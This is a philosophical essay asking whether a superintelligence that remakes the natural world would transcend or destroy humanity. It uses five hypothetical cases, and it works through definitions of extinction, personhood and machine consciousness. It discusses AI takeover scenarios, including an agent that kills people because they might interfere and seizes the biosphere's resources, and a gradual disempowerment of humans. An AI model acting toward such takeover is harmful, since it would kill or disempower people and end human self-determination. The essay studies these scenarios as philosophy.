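# Would a superintelligence that absorbs or remakes the natural world transcend humanity or destroy it?

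## The question and five cases to test answers on

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking and planning. No such agent exists yet. Many who write about superintelligence imagine it taking control of the Earth's matter, energy and living systems, including people. Some think this would be humanity's next stage, a larger life without bodies that tire and die, while others think it would be the end of humanity and of much else worth having. Parts of the dispute are old philosophical problems, such as what makes someone the same person over time, or whether a forest has any value apart from its uses.

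Suppose the agent scans each human brain, runs the scans as software, and builds the computers out of what used to be soil, trees and bodies. The two sides could agree on every physical fact about this event and still disagree about whether humanity transcended its limits or was destroyed by the agent.

Something similar happened to Latin. It died, in the sense that nobody now grows up speaking it. It also turned into Italian, Spanish and French, since parents and children never stopped understanding each other. Both statements are true because the first is about the language Cicero spoke and the second is about an unbroken line of speakers, so further research into sound changes would not show that only one is right. "Humanity" can also mean different things. Humanity transcends its old limits only if it still exists afterwards, free of them, and it is destroyed if it no longer exists. If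 "humanity" means the biological species, the scanning looks like destruction, but if it means a line of minds that inherit from one another, the scanning may look like transcendence.

The comparison is limited, because the change from Latin to Italian killed nobody, while the scan may well kill the person being scanned. Nobody knows at present whether a scanned brain running as software would feel anything. So the disagreement is partly about words, but also about what is worth keeping and about facts that no one yet knows how to check.

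### Four terms

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes superintelligence as AI that surpasses the brightest human minds across all domains, or even the combined intelligence of humanity. An agent that played chess, ran hospitals and negotiated treaties better than the people who now do these things would qualify, but a program that could only beat grandmasters at chess would not. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out that there is no agreed technical threshold, so people could disagree about whether a given system had crossed it. The definition covers only the agent's ability, not what it wants or whether it has experiences.

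Developers and critics now treat such an agent as a near prospect, partly because of a result in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and two organisations behind the proof-checking tools certified it a day later, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concluded that models will be intelligent enough to automate AI research and improve themselves. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in lectures that appear in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers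 finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects in Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) that progress in fields where a machine can grade the answers does not carry over to work that needs experiments in the real world. If he is right, the question is less urgent but otherwise unchanged.

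*Final value* is the value a thing has for its own sake, rather than for what it brings about. Freedom from pain may have final value, but the visit to the dentist that brings it about does not. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) separate final value from intrinsic value, which, in the sense they take from the philosopher G. E. Moore, depends only on a thing's internal properties. The difference matters for forests. If two forests matched leaf for leaf, but one grew over ten thousand years without anybody's plan and the agent assembled the other last week, their internal properties would be the same. Someone who values the old forest more, for its own sake, therefore values its history, and is claiming a final value that is not intrinsic in Moore's sense. People do seem to value nature this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic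 Value* gives wildernesses "untouched by human hand" as one example of what some people consider valuable in itself, and being untouched is a fact about the past.

*Moral status* belongs to anything whose interests count morally in their own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* adds that others can wrong such a being. Kicking a dog for fun wrongs the dog, whereas kicking a parked car wrongs at most its owner. The Cambridge University Press chapter *Moral Status* explains that this is because the dog has interests: things can go well or badly for it, but not for a car or a painting. A painting may still have final value without moral status, and much of the difficulty ahead comes from this difference between the two notions. A coral reef might be worth keeping for its own sake even if no one can wrong it, and a machine could be the most impressive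 object on the planet without having any interests.

*Value loss* is the fall in how good the world is when things worth having for their own sake disappear and nothing of equal worth replaces them. Suppose a string quartet breaks up after forty years, and its pupils form another that plays just as well. There is no value loss if good playing is all that counts, but there is if the way the original four listened to one another had a value that no other group could make up for. Most of the disagreement over a remade planet is about what counts as "of equal worth".

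### The cases

General answers to the question tend to sound plausible until one applies them to a specific case. The five imaginary cases below are meant for testing such answers, and none is a forecast.

| Case | People | Wild nature | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | The agent kills everyone | Becomes machinery | The agent's alone |
| Replacement | Freely stop having children; machines inherit the planet | Passes to the machines, with no guarantee | Human to the end, then the machines' |
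| Upload | All agree to live on as software | Becomes hardware that runs them and a simulated nature | Everyone's for the move itself, uncertain afterwards |
| Absorption | Bodies remain, separate persons do not | Forests remain, wild processes do not | One mind's |
| Stewardship | Live on | Lives on | The agent's, in everything important |

In the conversion case, the agent has an arbitrary goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as it can. It kills people without malice, because they might interfere, and takes the biosphere's matter and energy because they are useful for almost any goal. Nearly everyone would call this destruction, so any definition of "humanity" that counts the pi machine as a continuation of humanity is probably too broad.

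In the replacement case, nobody dies early or is forced into anything. The machines that replace humans are conscious and flourish, and their lives go at least as well as human lives did. The case assumes that people choose this freely, which is a strong assumption because a superintelligence could perhaps talk people into almost anything. The case must therefore also specify that no one manipulated them. Some writers defend roughly this outcome. A reader who still finds it terrible needs a reason that doesn't depend on anyone being killed.

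In the upload case, everyone agrees to be uploaded. Real populations never agree unanimously, but assuming they do removes the problem of human dissenters and leaves two others. One is whether the people who agreed wake up in the software or die and leave good copies behind. The other is that wolves and whales had no say, although the change ends their world too. The uploaded people's freedom may also be fragile, because the agent maintains the hardware they live on and they can decide only as much as it allows.

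The absorption case is close to the reverse. The planet might look the same from the air, with forests where they were and people walking about. But the agent has linked every brain and every ecosystem into a single mind. Nobody has private thoughts any more or wants anything that the rest of the mind does not. The mind also controls when rivers flood. The case leaves open whether people agreed to be linked, because the question of who is left afterwards is the same either way.

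In the stewardship case, everyone survives, including the lynxes. People fall in love, quarrel, keep gardens and write books, but they do not decide whether there will be a war, how many people the Earth should hold, or whether the agent stays in charge. A simple count of survivors would miss this. Christiano holds that even if people live through an AI takeover, it would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". Amadori and colleagues list permanent disempowerment beside extinction among the outcomes that worry experts. They describe one route that involves no sudden conquest, in which AI systems gradually replace humans in economic, political and social functions and gain control as they do. How bad this would be is less obvious than either source suggests. Plenty of people have lived good lives under governments they could not influence, but those governments could fall,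 and the agent might last as long as the planet.

### Survival, goodness and entitlement

People who say a superintelligence would "transcend" or "destroy" humanity are usually answering three questions at once. The first is whether something survives, such as the species, a culture, or a particular person. The second is whether the result is good, and the third is whether anyone had the right to bring it about.

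These are easy to tell apart in ordinary life. A man who forges his aunt's will and leaves her money to a hospital may produce an excellent result, but he had no right to do it. A couple are entitled to decide against having children, even if the child would have been happy and the world a little better for it. A prisoner in constant pain survives, but no one thinks this proves that things are going well.

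People tend to confuse the three questions when they think about a remade planet, mostly because the conversion case comes to mind first. The answer to all three is no in that case, so nobody has to ask which answer led to their verdict. The other cases separate the questions. In the replacement case, the species ends, total happiness may rise, and the people who made the choice were choosing about their own lives. In the stewardship case, the species continues, but whether the agent was entitled to do this depends on how it came to rule, which might have been by force or through a long series of votes.

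Some common arguments therefore prove less than they seem to. Evidence that uploaded people would be happier than embodied ones bears on whether the outcome is good, but it doesn't show that they would be the same people, so it can't by itself establish that anyone transcended. Similarly, if the agent never asked permission, it did wrong, but whether humanity survived is a separate question.

Of the three questions, entitlement is the only one people already face, before any superintelligence exists. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view among AI researchers in one survey was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". That is his summary of other people's guesses, so the number deserves little weight. But even if the chance were 1%, developers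 would be running the risk on behalf of billions of people who have not agreed to it, and a good outcome would not mean they had agreed. Wang, who is building the technology, makes a related complaint about his own industry. By Raj's account, he calls it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. Even if an agent were perfectly safe, in the sense of harming no one, the question of who had handed society over to it would remain.

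### An order for judging

Some of these questions depend on the answers to others. We have to define "humanity" first, because without a definition we can't tell whether humanity survived. The next question is what makes humans distinct. If a person is something more than the arrangement of their matter, then copying that arrangement, as in the upload case, may not preserve the person. If a person is that arrangement, or what it does, an upload might still preserve them.

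Whether individuals survive is a separate step, since a line can continue while everyone in it dies, as family lines do. Once it is clear who would be left, the next step is to ask what their successor, whoever or whatever it is, would value. If only the successor remains, nearly everything depends on its values, because a successor that cares nothing for music or friendship has no reason to keep either going. Less depends on them if the old population lives on with its own attachments.

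Only then can we weigh what has been lost, what has replaced it, and whether the improvement could justify the replacement. We consider the natural world separately after that, because in a comparison of human lives with their successors, a forest tends to count only as scenery or raw material, which leaves out any final value it may have. A reader who thinks wild nature matters most could start with the natural world instead, and would reach a verdict on the upload case much sooner.

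Entitlement has no fixed place in the order because it comes up at any step where someone stands to lose and has not agreed. The choice of goals for the agent comes last because it depends on all the other answers, including the unsettled ones. Whoever sets those goals may have to do it before the arguments are over, and will then need to know which mistakes could be corrected later. Killing everyone could not be corrected, but a forest left standing for another century while people argue could still be turned into hardware.

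## What has to survive for humanity to count as surviving

The simplest definition of humanity is all living members of the species *Homo sapiens*. On this definition, humanity ends when the last of them dies. Most people probably have something like this in mind when they hear the word "extinction", but many philosophers who write about the long-term future use wider definitions.

### Who counts

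Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that today's decisions should give heavy weight to effects on the far future, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status. These descendants could belong to another species and need not be biological. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) also uses a broad definition, but extends it to new kinds of moral agents, meaning beings that can act on moral reasons. A machine that could suffer terribly but couldn't tell right from wrong might therefore count as human under Greaves and MacAskill's definition but not under Ord's.

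Nick Bostrom defines humanity most widely, as Earth-originating intelligent life. If every human died and crows evolved into city-builders twenty million years later, humanity would exist again by his definition. Greaves and MacAskill could deny this, because the crows would not be our descendants.

In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns tests the definition of humanity as a species on three imagined disasters. In the first, one man and one woman survive and can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, so nobody composes music or does science again. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny. She thinks humanity is over in each case, even though the species still exists. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. This excludes machines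 that could do everything humans do, and she recognizes that excluding them requires a reason. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she answers that it matters to us that our own species makes the discoveries, even if it may not matter from the point of view of the universe which species does.

Flourishing seems to me the wrong thing to put in a definition of this kind.

Suppose the tyranny falls after eighty years and life becomes good again. On Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity would have gone extinct and then come back, even though parents were raising children the whole time. It is more natural to think that humanity survived the tyranny but suffered under it. She recognizes this alternative when she discusses Johann Frick, a philosopher who holds that we have reason to keep humanity going in a flourishing state. Flourishing might be part of what humanity is, or it might only make humanity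 worth keeping.

### Lines of descent

Even the species definition is less simple than it looks, because biologists disagree about what a species is. In 1974 the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that each species is one particular thing with a beginning and an end, and that organisms are parts of it rather than examples of it. Gold, by contrast, is a kind of thing, and any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from. The philosopher David Hull developed Ghiselin's idea in 1978. He held that an animal exactly like an extinct pterodactyl would belong to a new species if it evolved from different ancestors.

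On this view, being human depends on ancestry, not ability. The people who lose their reason to the virus are as human as anyone else, and an alien who wrote better sonnets than Shakespeare would not be human. A species also needs new members to survive. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if young trees replace old ones, and contrasts it with the Great Sphinx, which Egypt can preserve without building more.

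A line of descent can change so much that taxonomists give its later members a new name. Many palaeontologists think a large ice-age bison, *Bison antiquus*, gradually became the smaller American bison of today. If they are right, *Bison antiquus* no longer exists, but its line never ended. Biologists call this pseudoextinction. Since taxonomists choose where to divide the line, it would be odd if anything of great moral importance happened at that point.

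The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the movements that hope for such a future, describes in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023) a possible future in which genetic engineering produces a new species over one or two generations and the remaining *Homo sapiens* then die out. But every member of the new species would have human parents or grandparents, so this would be a *transformation*, in which existing people or their lineage continue in a new form. In a *replacement*, humans end and other beings take their place.

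Machines built by humans are not their biological descendants, because they carry no human genes. The roboticist Hans Moravec nevertheless called them humanity's "artificial progeny", and he had a point, since today's AI models learn words and arguments from vast amounts of human writing. But inheriting material is not enough for descent. Ludwik Zamenhof, who published Esperanto in 1887, took most of its vocabulary from Latin and the languages that grew out of it. Yet Esperanto doesn't descend from Latin as Italian does, because Zamenhof designed it, whereas communities of speakers gradually changed Latin into Italian. A machine that engineers train on human texts resembles Esperanto more than Italian.

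Moravec's defenders could reply that culture has its own lines of descent, and that these matter more than genes. An adopted daughter inherits her parents' language and recipes, and she is no less their daughter for having different genes. But the pi-calculating agent in the conversion case may also have learned from human texts, and if cultural inheritance were enough, it would then be our descendant too. Anyone who wants to include flourishing machines but exclude this agent needs a further condition, such as moral status, and that condition, rather than descent, would distinguish them.

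Uploads are harder to classify. Each begins as a copy of a particular human brain, so it has a link to a human being that a newly designed machine lacks. Biologists wouldn't call the copying reproduction, but a human lineage might continue through uploads even if nobody survived the scan.

### Kinds of extinction

Torres counts at least six types of human extinction, and five of them are useful for the cases here. *Terminal extinction* occurs if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. If everyone died but a machine later raised children from frozen embryos, the extinction would not have been terminal. *Final extinction* occurs if the species disappears forever and leaves no successors. *Normative extinction* occurs if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have. Consciousness is the usual example. Torres imagines beings who run experiments, write poetry and sit in bars exactly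 as we do but feel nothing.

The other two get less attention. *Phyletic extinction*, which Torres discusses in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, is pseudoextinction applied to humans, where *Homo sapiens* turns into a posthuman species. *Premature extinction* is one of the topics in FUTURES Podcast's *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller* (2023), and presumably means extinction before humanity has done something it ought to have done. Torres has also changed the labels. In the earlier Daily Nous piece, "terminal" extinction already implies that humanity leaves no successors, whereas in 2023 only "final" extinction does.

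By the 2023 definitions, the conversion case is a terminal extinction. Torres argues, using an agent that makes paperclips instead of one that calculates pi, that it would not be a final extinction, because the agent is humanity's successor. It would be a normative extinction, because a machine that only makes paperclips lacks almost everything one might hope for in a successor. But Torres describes a successor as anything that comes after us, which would include cockroaches. If a successor must continue something humans were doing, the pi machine probably isn't one, and the conversion case is also a final extinction.

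The absorption and stewardship cases involve none of these types, because *Homo sapiens* still exists in both. Someone who worries only about extinction therefore has no objection to either, even though people lose their private thoughts under absorption and their power to govern themselves under stewardship.

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes *going extinct*, the process, from *being extinct*, the state that follows. The process would be the killing of about eight billion people in the conversion case, while in the replacement case people would grow old in a world with fewer and fewer children. Both end with no humans left. Moral theories differ on whether that state is bad in itself or whether only the suffering and early deaths leading to it count.

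The most important moment may come before the last death, however. When the last male northern white rhinoceros died in 2018, two females were still alive, but they could not continue the subspecies without laboratory help. Biologists call such a population functionally extinct. In the replacement case, humanity could be in the same position for decades, with millions of elderly people still alive but too old to have children, even if they decided they had made a mistake.

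How we define humanity affects whether it counts as extinct, but not how many people die. Under a wide enough definition, humanity would count as surviving no matter how many people the superintelligence killed.

### How humanity could "survive" the death of everyone

Torres points out that on the wider definitions of humanity, *Homo sapiens* could vanish entirely, perhaps soon, without "human extinction" having occurred. Human extinction means, at a minimum, that humanity existed at one time and that nothing belonging to it exists at some later time. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include a superintelligence that people built on Earth. If that superintelligence killed everyone and kept running, human extinction would not have occurred under his definition.

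Bostrom could avoid this by denying that a machine is alive. But then uploaded people would not be alive either, and Finneron-Burns lists him among the philosophers who see such machines as part of humanity. He could instead require consciousness, which would exclude an agent that feels nothing but not one that enjoys its work. Greaves and MacAskill are in a better position because their definition includes the agent only if it is our descendant and has a moral status at least comparable to ours. But if it met both conditions, humanity would count as having survived even if all that remained was one contented machine on a planet of hardware.

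On Bostrom's definition of human extinction, we could know that humanity had avoided extinction and still know almost nothing about what happened to people. This doesn't mean he is indifferent to mass killing. He uses "existential catastrophe" for outcomes that ruin humanity's future, including one in which a small human population survives in misery, and he could apply it to the pi machine as well.

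The table sets four definitions against the five cases.

| Humanity is | Conversion | Replacement | Upload | Absorption | Stewardship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Ends | Ends | Ends | Survives | Survives |
| *Homo sapiens* and descendants of comparable moral status | Ends, unless the agent is such a descendant | Survives, if machines can be descendants | Survives, if uploads have that status | Survives | Survives |
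| Earth-originating intelligent life | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Ends | Ends | Ends | Unclear | Survives, if people flourish |

Humanity survives in every case under Bostrom's definition, so it doesn't help us choose between them. The species definition handles the conversion case better but seems strange in the absorption case, where humanity counts as surviving because people's bodies are intact, even though they no longer have thoughts of their own. Finneron-Burns's definition gives no clear answer in the absorption case. The single mind might reason brilliantly and compose music, but it is hard to know whether the human bodies that belong to it are flourishing, or whether the question even makes sense.

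### Agreeing on a word

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Its drafters did not specify whose extinction they meant. Torres claims that some notable signatories would not mind if *Homo sapiens* disappeared, as long as the right successors took over. The evidence for this is mostly the published work of a few writers, including Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill, and Torres accepts that not every signatory shares their outlook. Signing the statement doesn't show how someone defines extinction, so the claim is fairly speculative for signatories who have not written on the subject.

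Not everyone in these circles uses a wide definition. The *Human extinction* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines human extinction as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*. It also lists human extinction as one of the three main types of existential catastrophe in Ord's typology, although Ord uses "humanity" to include new moral agents. A reader who went from the entry to Ord's book could easily use "human extinction" for two different events without noticing.

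The mistake can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose two politicians, Anna and Tomás, campaign for a treaty against human extinction. Anna wants there to be human beings, with bodies and families. Tomás wants there to be conscious, flourishing minds of some kind, and he fears that careless engineers will leave the planet to something like the pi machine. They work together happily for ten years. Then engineers build machines that are conscious and flourish, and Tomás proposes that people stop having children and let the machines inherit the planet. He thinks this carries out the treaty, which Anna thinks he has betrayed.

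The replacement case would have exposed the difference between Anna and Tomás. They could have been asked whether the treaty has failed if the last human dies peacefully and conscious machines live on. The conversion case would not have helped, because they both oppose that outcome. They could also have each replaced "human extinction" in the draft with what they meant by it. Anna would have written "the death of the last *Homo sapiens*", and Tomás would have refused to sign a treaty with that wording.

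This wouldn't catch a second misunderstanding. A third campaigner, Ines, might share Anna's definition but object only to the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. She would have no complaint about Tomás's plan, provided that people chose it freely. To find this out, one has to ask whether she would still object to extinction if nobody suffered or died early. Torres calls the statement "I oppose human extinction" meaningless without such details. That is a little too strong, since all three campaigners oppose killing everyone and leaving nothing behind. But the statement is a poor guide to what they would do about anything else.

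### Whether a definition can settle the moral question

Tomás can't win the argument by defining "humanity" to include these machines. He and Anna agreed to preserve humanity, and respected philosophers do use such a definition, but Anna meant her own species when she agreed, so nothing she accepted implies that his plan keeps the agreement. She could make a similar mistake by arguing that his plan is terrible because it is extinction and extinction is terrible. Many people who call extinction terrible are thinking of wars and plagues, and the replacement case involves neither. She would need to explain what is bad about a peaceful extinction.

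A wide definition of humanity doesn't change what is lost either. If the agent kills everyone, a follower of Bostrom can't call it human extinction, but can still call it an existential catastrophe, a normative extinction or the genocide of *Homo sapiens*. We can also ask whether value has been lost without using the word "humanity".

The same thing happens with narrow definitions. If humanity is the species, Tomás can admit that he is proposing human extinction and ask Anna why she minds. Finneron-Burns deliberately chose a definition that reflects what people value about humans, but under it, two people who disagree about what a flourishing life is may be unable to agree on whether humanity still exists, even when they are looking at the same crowd.

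A definition of humanity is still useful for deciding what a treaty or a promise covers, but to judge the five cases it is better to name the thing that continues. In the upload case, that might be a culture, a line of descent that runs through the scans, or the people who agreed to be scanned. A culture is the easiest to check, since we could see whether the uploads still told the old stories and celebrated the old holidays. It is much harder to know whether the people themselves are still there, partly because philosophers disagree about whether a person is anything more than the matter in their body and its arrangement.

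## Whether humans are more than the matter they are made of

One short argument would make most of the worry about a remade planet pointless. Humans consist of atoms and so do machines, and an agent that turns people into machinery destroys no atoms along the way. We can call this the levelling argument, because it puts a person, a forest and a pi machine on the same level:

1. A human being is only atoms.
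2. Atoms that someone has rearranged are still atoms.
3. So an agent that rearranges human beings destroys nothing of worth.

Few people defend this view in such a bare form. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a critique of Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, describes a similar one. On that view, if human distinctiveness is only one of the many biological configurations that evolution has produced and discarded, it is hard to say why anyone should be very concerned when it disappears too.

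### A burnt manuscript

In 1852 Nikolai Gogol burned most of the second part of his novel *Dead Souls*. The fire destroyed the chapters, which depended on the order of the words, even though all the atoms of the paper and ink survived as smoke and ash. The levelling argument's conclusion requires the further premise that a thing's worth depends only on which atoms are in it, and nobody believes this about novels, bridges or food.

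Physicalism, the view that everything about a person is physical or fixed by physical facts, doesn't imply that premise. The arrangement of atoms is a physical fact, and so is their history. A physicalist thinks that a person contains no extra, non-physical ingredient but can still do things that loose atoms can't, such as whistle. A physicalist can also prefer their grandmother's ring to an identical one from a shop because she wore it.

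The philosopher Hans Jonas emphasised that living things stay alive by exchanging matter with their surroundings. Most of the atoms in a ten-year-old girl have left her by the time she is thirty, and nobody mourns them. If she dies at thirty, her family mourns her even though her atoms are all still there.

The levelling argument also can't help defend what the agent does, because if rearranging atoms can't make anything worse, it can't make anything better either. Setting a broken leg would then be no improvement, and neither would replacing miserable people with happy machines.

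A more careful defender would say that other arrangements of matter could be worth as much as humans are. Physicalism gives this claim some support. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy has no parents, so on Hull's view of species it isn't human. But if physical facts fix everything about a mind, the copy presumably feels pain just as Davidson would have. It is therefore hard for a physicalist to maintain that only humans could have whatever makes humans valuable. It doesn't follow that a computer could have it, because a computer is physically very different from a man, and physicalism doesn't settle which arrangements of matter would be enough.

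### Six things that might set humans apart

The table lists six things that might make humans distinct. Its last column is based on the assumption that the machines and uploads in the five cases have whatever a machine can have.

| Candidate | Could a machine have it? | Cases that would end it on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| An immaterial soul | Not through engineering alone | Conversion, replacement, upload |
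| Living biology | Only if the machine were itself alive | Conversion and upload; replacement ends human biology |
| Functional organisation | Yes | Conversion; absorption, for separate human minds |
| Moral responsibility | Perhaps | Conversion; probably absorption; stewardship shrinks it |
| Relations to others | Perhaps | Conversion, absorption |
| Human ancestry | No | Conversion, replacement, probably upload |

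Someone can reject physicalism and hold that humans have an immaterial soul. Two Vatican offices, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, set out the Catholic version in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025). They write that a person "transcends the material world through the soul", but they hold that spirit and matter form a single nature, rather than a core inside a bodily shell. In their view, the human spirit doesn't normally know anything without the body.

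The Catholic objection to uploading is therefore that a perfect scan would leave out not only the soul but also the flesh, which is just as much part of the person. Descartes thought that mind and body were separate substances, and The New Atlantis connects his view to the hope of moving minds into machines, since both treat the body as something a person could do without. The dicasteries reject that view of the body. The Church teaches that souls survive death, so none of the five cases could destroy one. The conversion case would still kill every embodied person, and the peaceful replacement case would eventually leave the Earth without any.

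The Vatican has since returned to the subject twice. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) focuses on transhumanism and posthumanism, the movements that hope to enhance human beings or go beyond them. Pope Leo XIV then signed an encyclical on AI and the human person on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In it he states the conviction that humans always transcend "any possible technical simulation", as quoted in the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

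This is a stronger claim than the dicasteries' statement sixteen months earlier that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", because "currently" allows for better machines and "any possible" does not. Leo's reason is that people are called to a fullness of life, which they find in relationships and in giving themselves to others. A calling isn't a component that a more sensitive scanner could detect. In the same sentence he places people above the sum of their achievements. This is close to what many religious and secular writers mean by *dignity*, a worth that each person has regardless of ability and that a superintelligence would not gain more of by outperforming everyone.

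Engineers couldn't give a machine a soul, but Alan Turing pointed out in 1950 that an all-powerful God could. The people who built the machine would then be playing much the same role as parents. Nobody would know whether God had given it a soul, however, and the rest of the Catholic account is also hard to test. It holds that the spirit works through the body, so it expects brain injuries to change someone's memory and character, even though such changes might seem to count against a soul. This leaves an outsider few predictions to check, and the account will probably persuade only those who already have religious or philosophical reasons to accept it.

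### Living tissue or the right organisation

A physicalist who doubts that computers could feel anything can appeal to biology instead. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following an English rule book for matching Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and his answers are so good that they take him for a fluent speaker. He still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head, and still not know what any of the symbols meant.

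Searle thought that brains cause consciousness in roughly the way stomachs digest food. A computer can simulate digestion down to the last molecule without digesting any food, but a simulated pocket calculator really does add. Much of the dispute over machine consciousness is about whether feeling is more like digestion or addition.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently defended a version of the biological view. He argues that a program can move from one computer to another, but a brain has no clean division between software and hardware, because the activity of its cells keeps changing the cells. He also thinks that feelings are rooted in how the brain monitors and regulates the body to keep it alive, and an AI model has no body to keep alive. Seth thinks machine consciousness is unlikely on the path that developers are now following, and more plausible if machines come to resemble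 brains or living things, though he doesn't claim to have proved that machines can't be conscious.

Stewart (2024) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that feeling requires a central nervous system, which must grow and can't be manufactured or simulated. When people are afraid, their hearts race and their pupils widen, and he thinks software that imitates fear has nothing comparable. He adds that because AI can't feel pain, it can't really grasp what is wrong with murder, and any kindness it shows might disappear as soon as it calculates that something else is better. He compares such an AI to a psychopath who has learned to imitate empathy.

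Stewart argues persuasively that the body contributes a great deal to human feeling. But he doesn't explain why a nervous system has to grow in order to work, and describing what fear is like in humans doesn't show that nothing else could be afraid. People who are paralysed from the neck down still feel fear and love, although many of the signals between brain and body have stopped. Mice and whales also meet his criterion, since by his own account central nervous systems are more than 500 million years old. If living tissue is what matters, the upload case involves destroying it in every animal on Earth, a much larger loss than the human one alone.

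*Functionalism* is the view that a mind consists in what its parts do, whatever they are made of. In 1995, the philosopher David Chalmers published the best-known argument for applying something like it to consciousness. Suppose that silicon can't feel. Surgeons replace one of a woman's neurons with a chip that receives and passes on the same signals as the neuron did. The rest of her brain works as before, so she talks and behaves as before. The surgeons continue replacing neurons one at a time until her whole brain is silicon.

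If silicon can't feel, her experience must have disappeared at some point. It might have vanished all at once, but then replacing a single neuron out of tens of billions ended a full inner life. Otherwise it faded, so that halfway through she looks at a ripe tomato, experiences a washed-out pink, and sincerely reports a vivid red. She can't notice the error, because noticing would change what she goes on to think and say, and the chips keep that the same. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that an attentive, rational person could be so mistaken about her own experience. He concludes that it probably never faded, and that silicon can feel.

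People can be badly mistaken about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after a stroke insist they can see. But these patients have brain damage that affects how they think, and the woman in the example has none. Seth's objection is more serious, because he doubts the chips are possible. Neurons also take in nutrients, clear waste and respond to the chemicals around them, and a chip that did all this might be so much like a living cell that the experiment would no longer show anything about silicon.

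If Chalmers is right, an upload would be conscious, provided the scan copies enough detail. But his result covers only machines organised like a human brain, so it implies little about the machines in the replacement case, whose designers may have started from scratch. Chalmers isn't a physicalist. He thinks that consciousness is a further fact about the world, and that laws of nature tie it to how a system is organised. One can therefore believe in conscious machines without believing that humans are only matter.

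### Responsibility, relationships and ancestry

Jonas thought that responsibility makes humans distinct. His main example in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, is a newborn baby. The baby can do nothing for itself, and its mere presence obliges whoever can care for it to do so. As far as anyone knows, only humans can recognise such an obligation and answer for failing to meet it. Jonas thought that this ability must not disappear from the world, and that our first duty to the future is to make sure people still exist.

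A machine could perhaps be responsible if it understood reasons, could act on them and accepted blame when it failed to. Paying fines wouldn't be enough, since companies already do that. But Jonas thought we have a duty to keep human beings in existence, so even very conscientious machines wouldn't have satisfied him in the replacement case. The stewardship case would have worried him too, because responsibility for the Earth's future, his main concern, has passed to the agent. In the absorption case, a great mind might still have duties to whales, but no person could hold another to account.

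In the Confucian tradition, people become human through their relationships. Its central virtue, *ren*, or humaneness, begins with treating other people as human, and some interpreters conclude that a biological human becomes fully human only by recognising others as human. On this reading, a slaveholder who treats people as livestock damages his own humanity but not theirs. The reading also seems to exclude a newborn baby, or a grandfather with dementia who no longer recognises anyone. A Confucian can reply that the baby is already someone's daughter and the old man is still someone's grandfather, so they have a place among people even when they can't recognise others.

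A machine might come to have such a place as well. Turing's test is also relational, because the machine passes if the person talking to it takes it for a human. Fooling someone for an hour is hardly a relationship, but decades of mutual care might be. The absorption case seems worse by this standard than by almost any other, because relationships need at least two people and absorption leaves only one mind. Leo also thinks that human life finds its truth in relationships, so a Confucian and a Catholic could both object to the absorption case without agreeing about souls.

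Ancestry, in the sense of biological descent, is the only candidate that a machine certainly couldn't acquire later. It makes someone a member of the species, but it seems a poor explanation of why that person matters. If a laboratory assembled a baby from synthetic DNA, so that she had no ancestors, letting her go hungry would be just as terrible as if she had parents. Ancestry may still have another kind of value, as the history of an old forest does, and whether people may favour their own species depends partly on whether it has that value.

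The candidates differ most in the upload and absorption cases. Biology and ancestry survive absorption but are lost in uploading, while relationships and responsibility could survive uploading but not absorption. Someone who finds uploading horrifying and absorption tolerable probably thinks of humans as living bodies with a long history. Many people would have the opposite reaction, probably because they are thinking of what people do for and with one another.

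### A rich world with nobody in it

On most views, the machines' relationships, music, science and long lives would matter much less if the machines felt nothing. Many writers therefore think the decisive question is whether the successors are conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be them.
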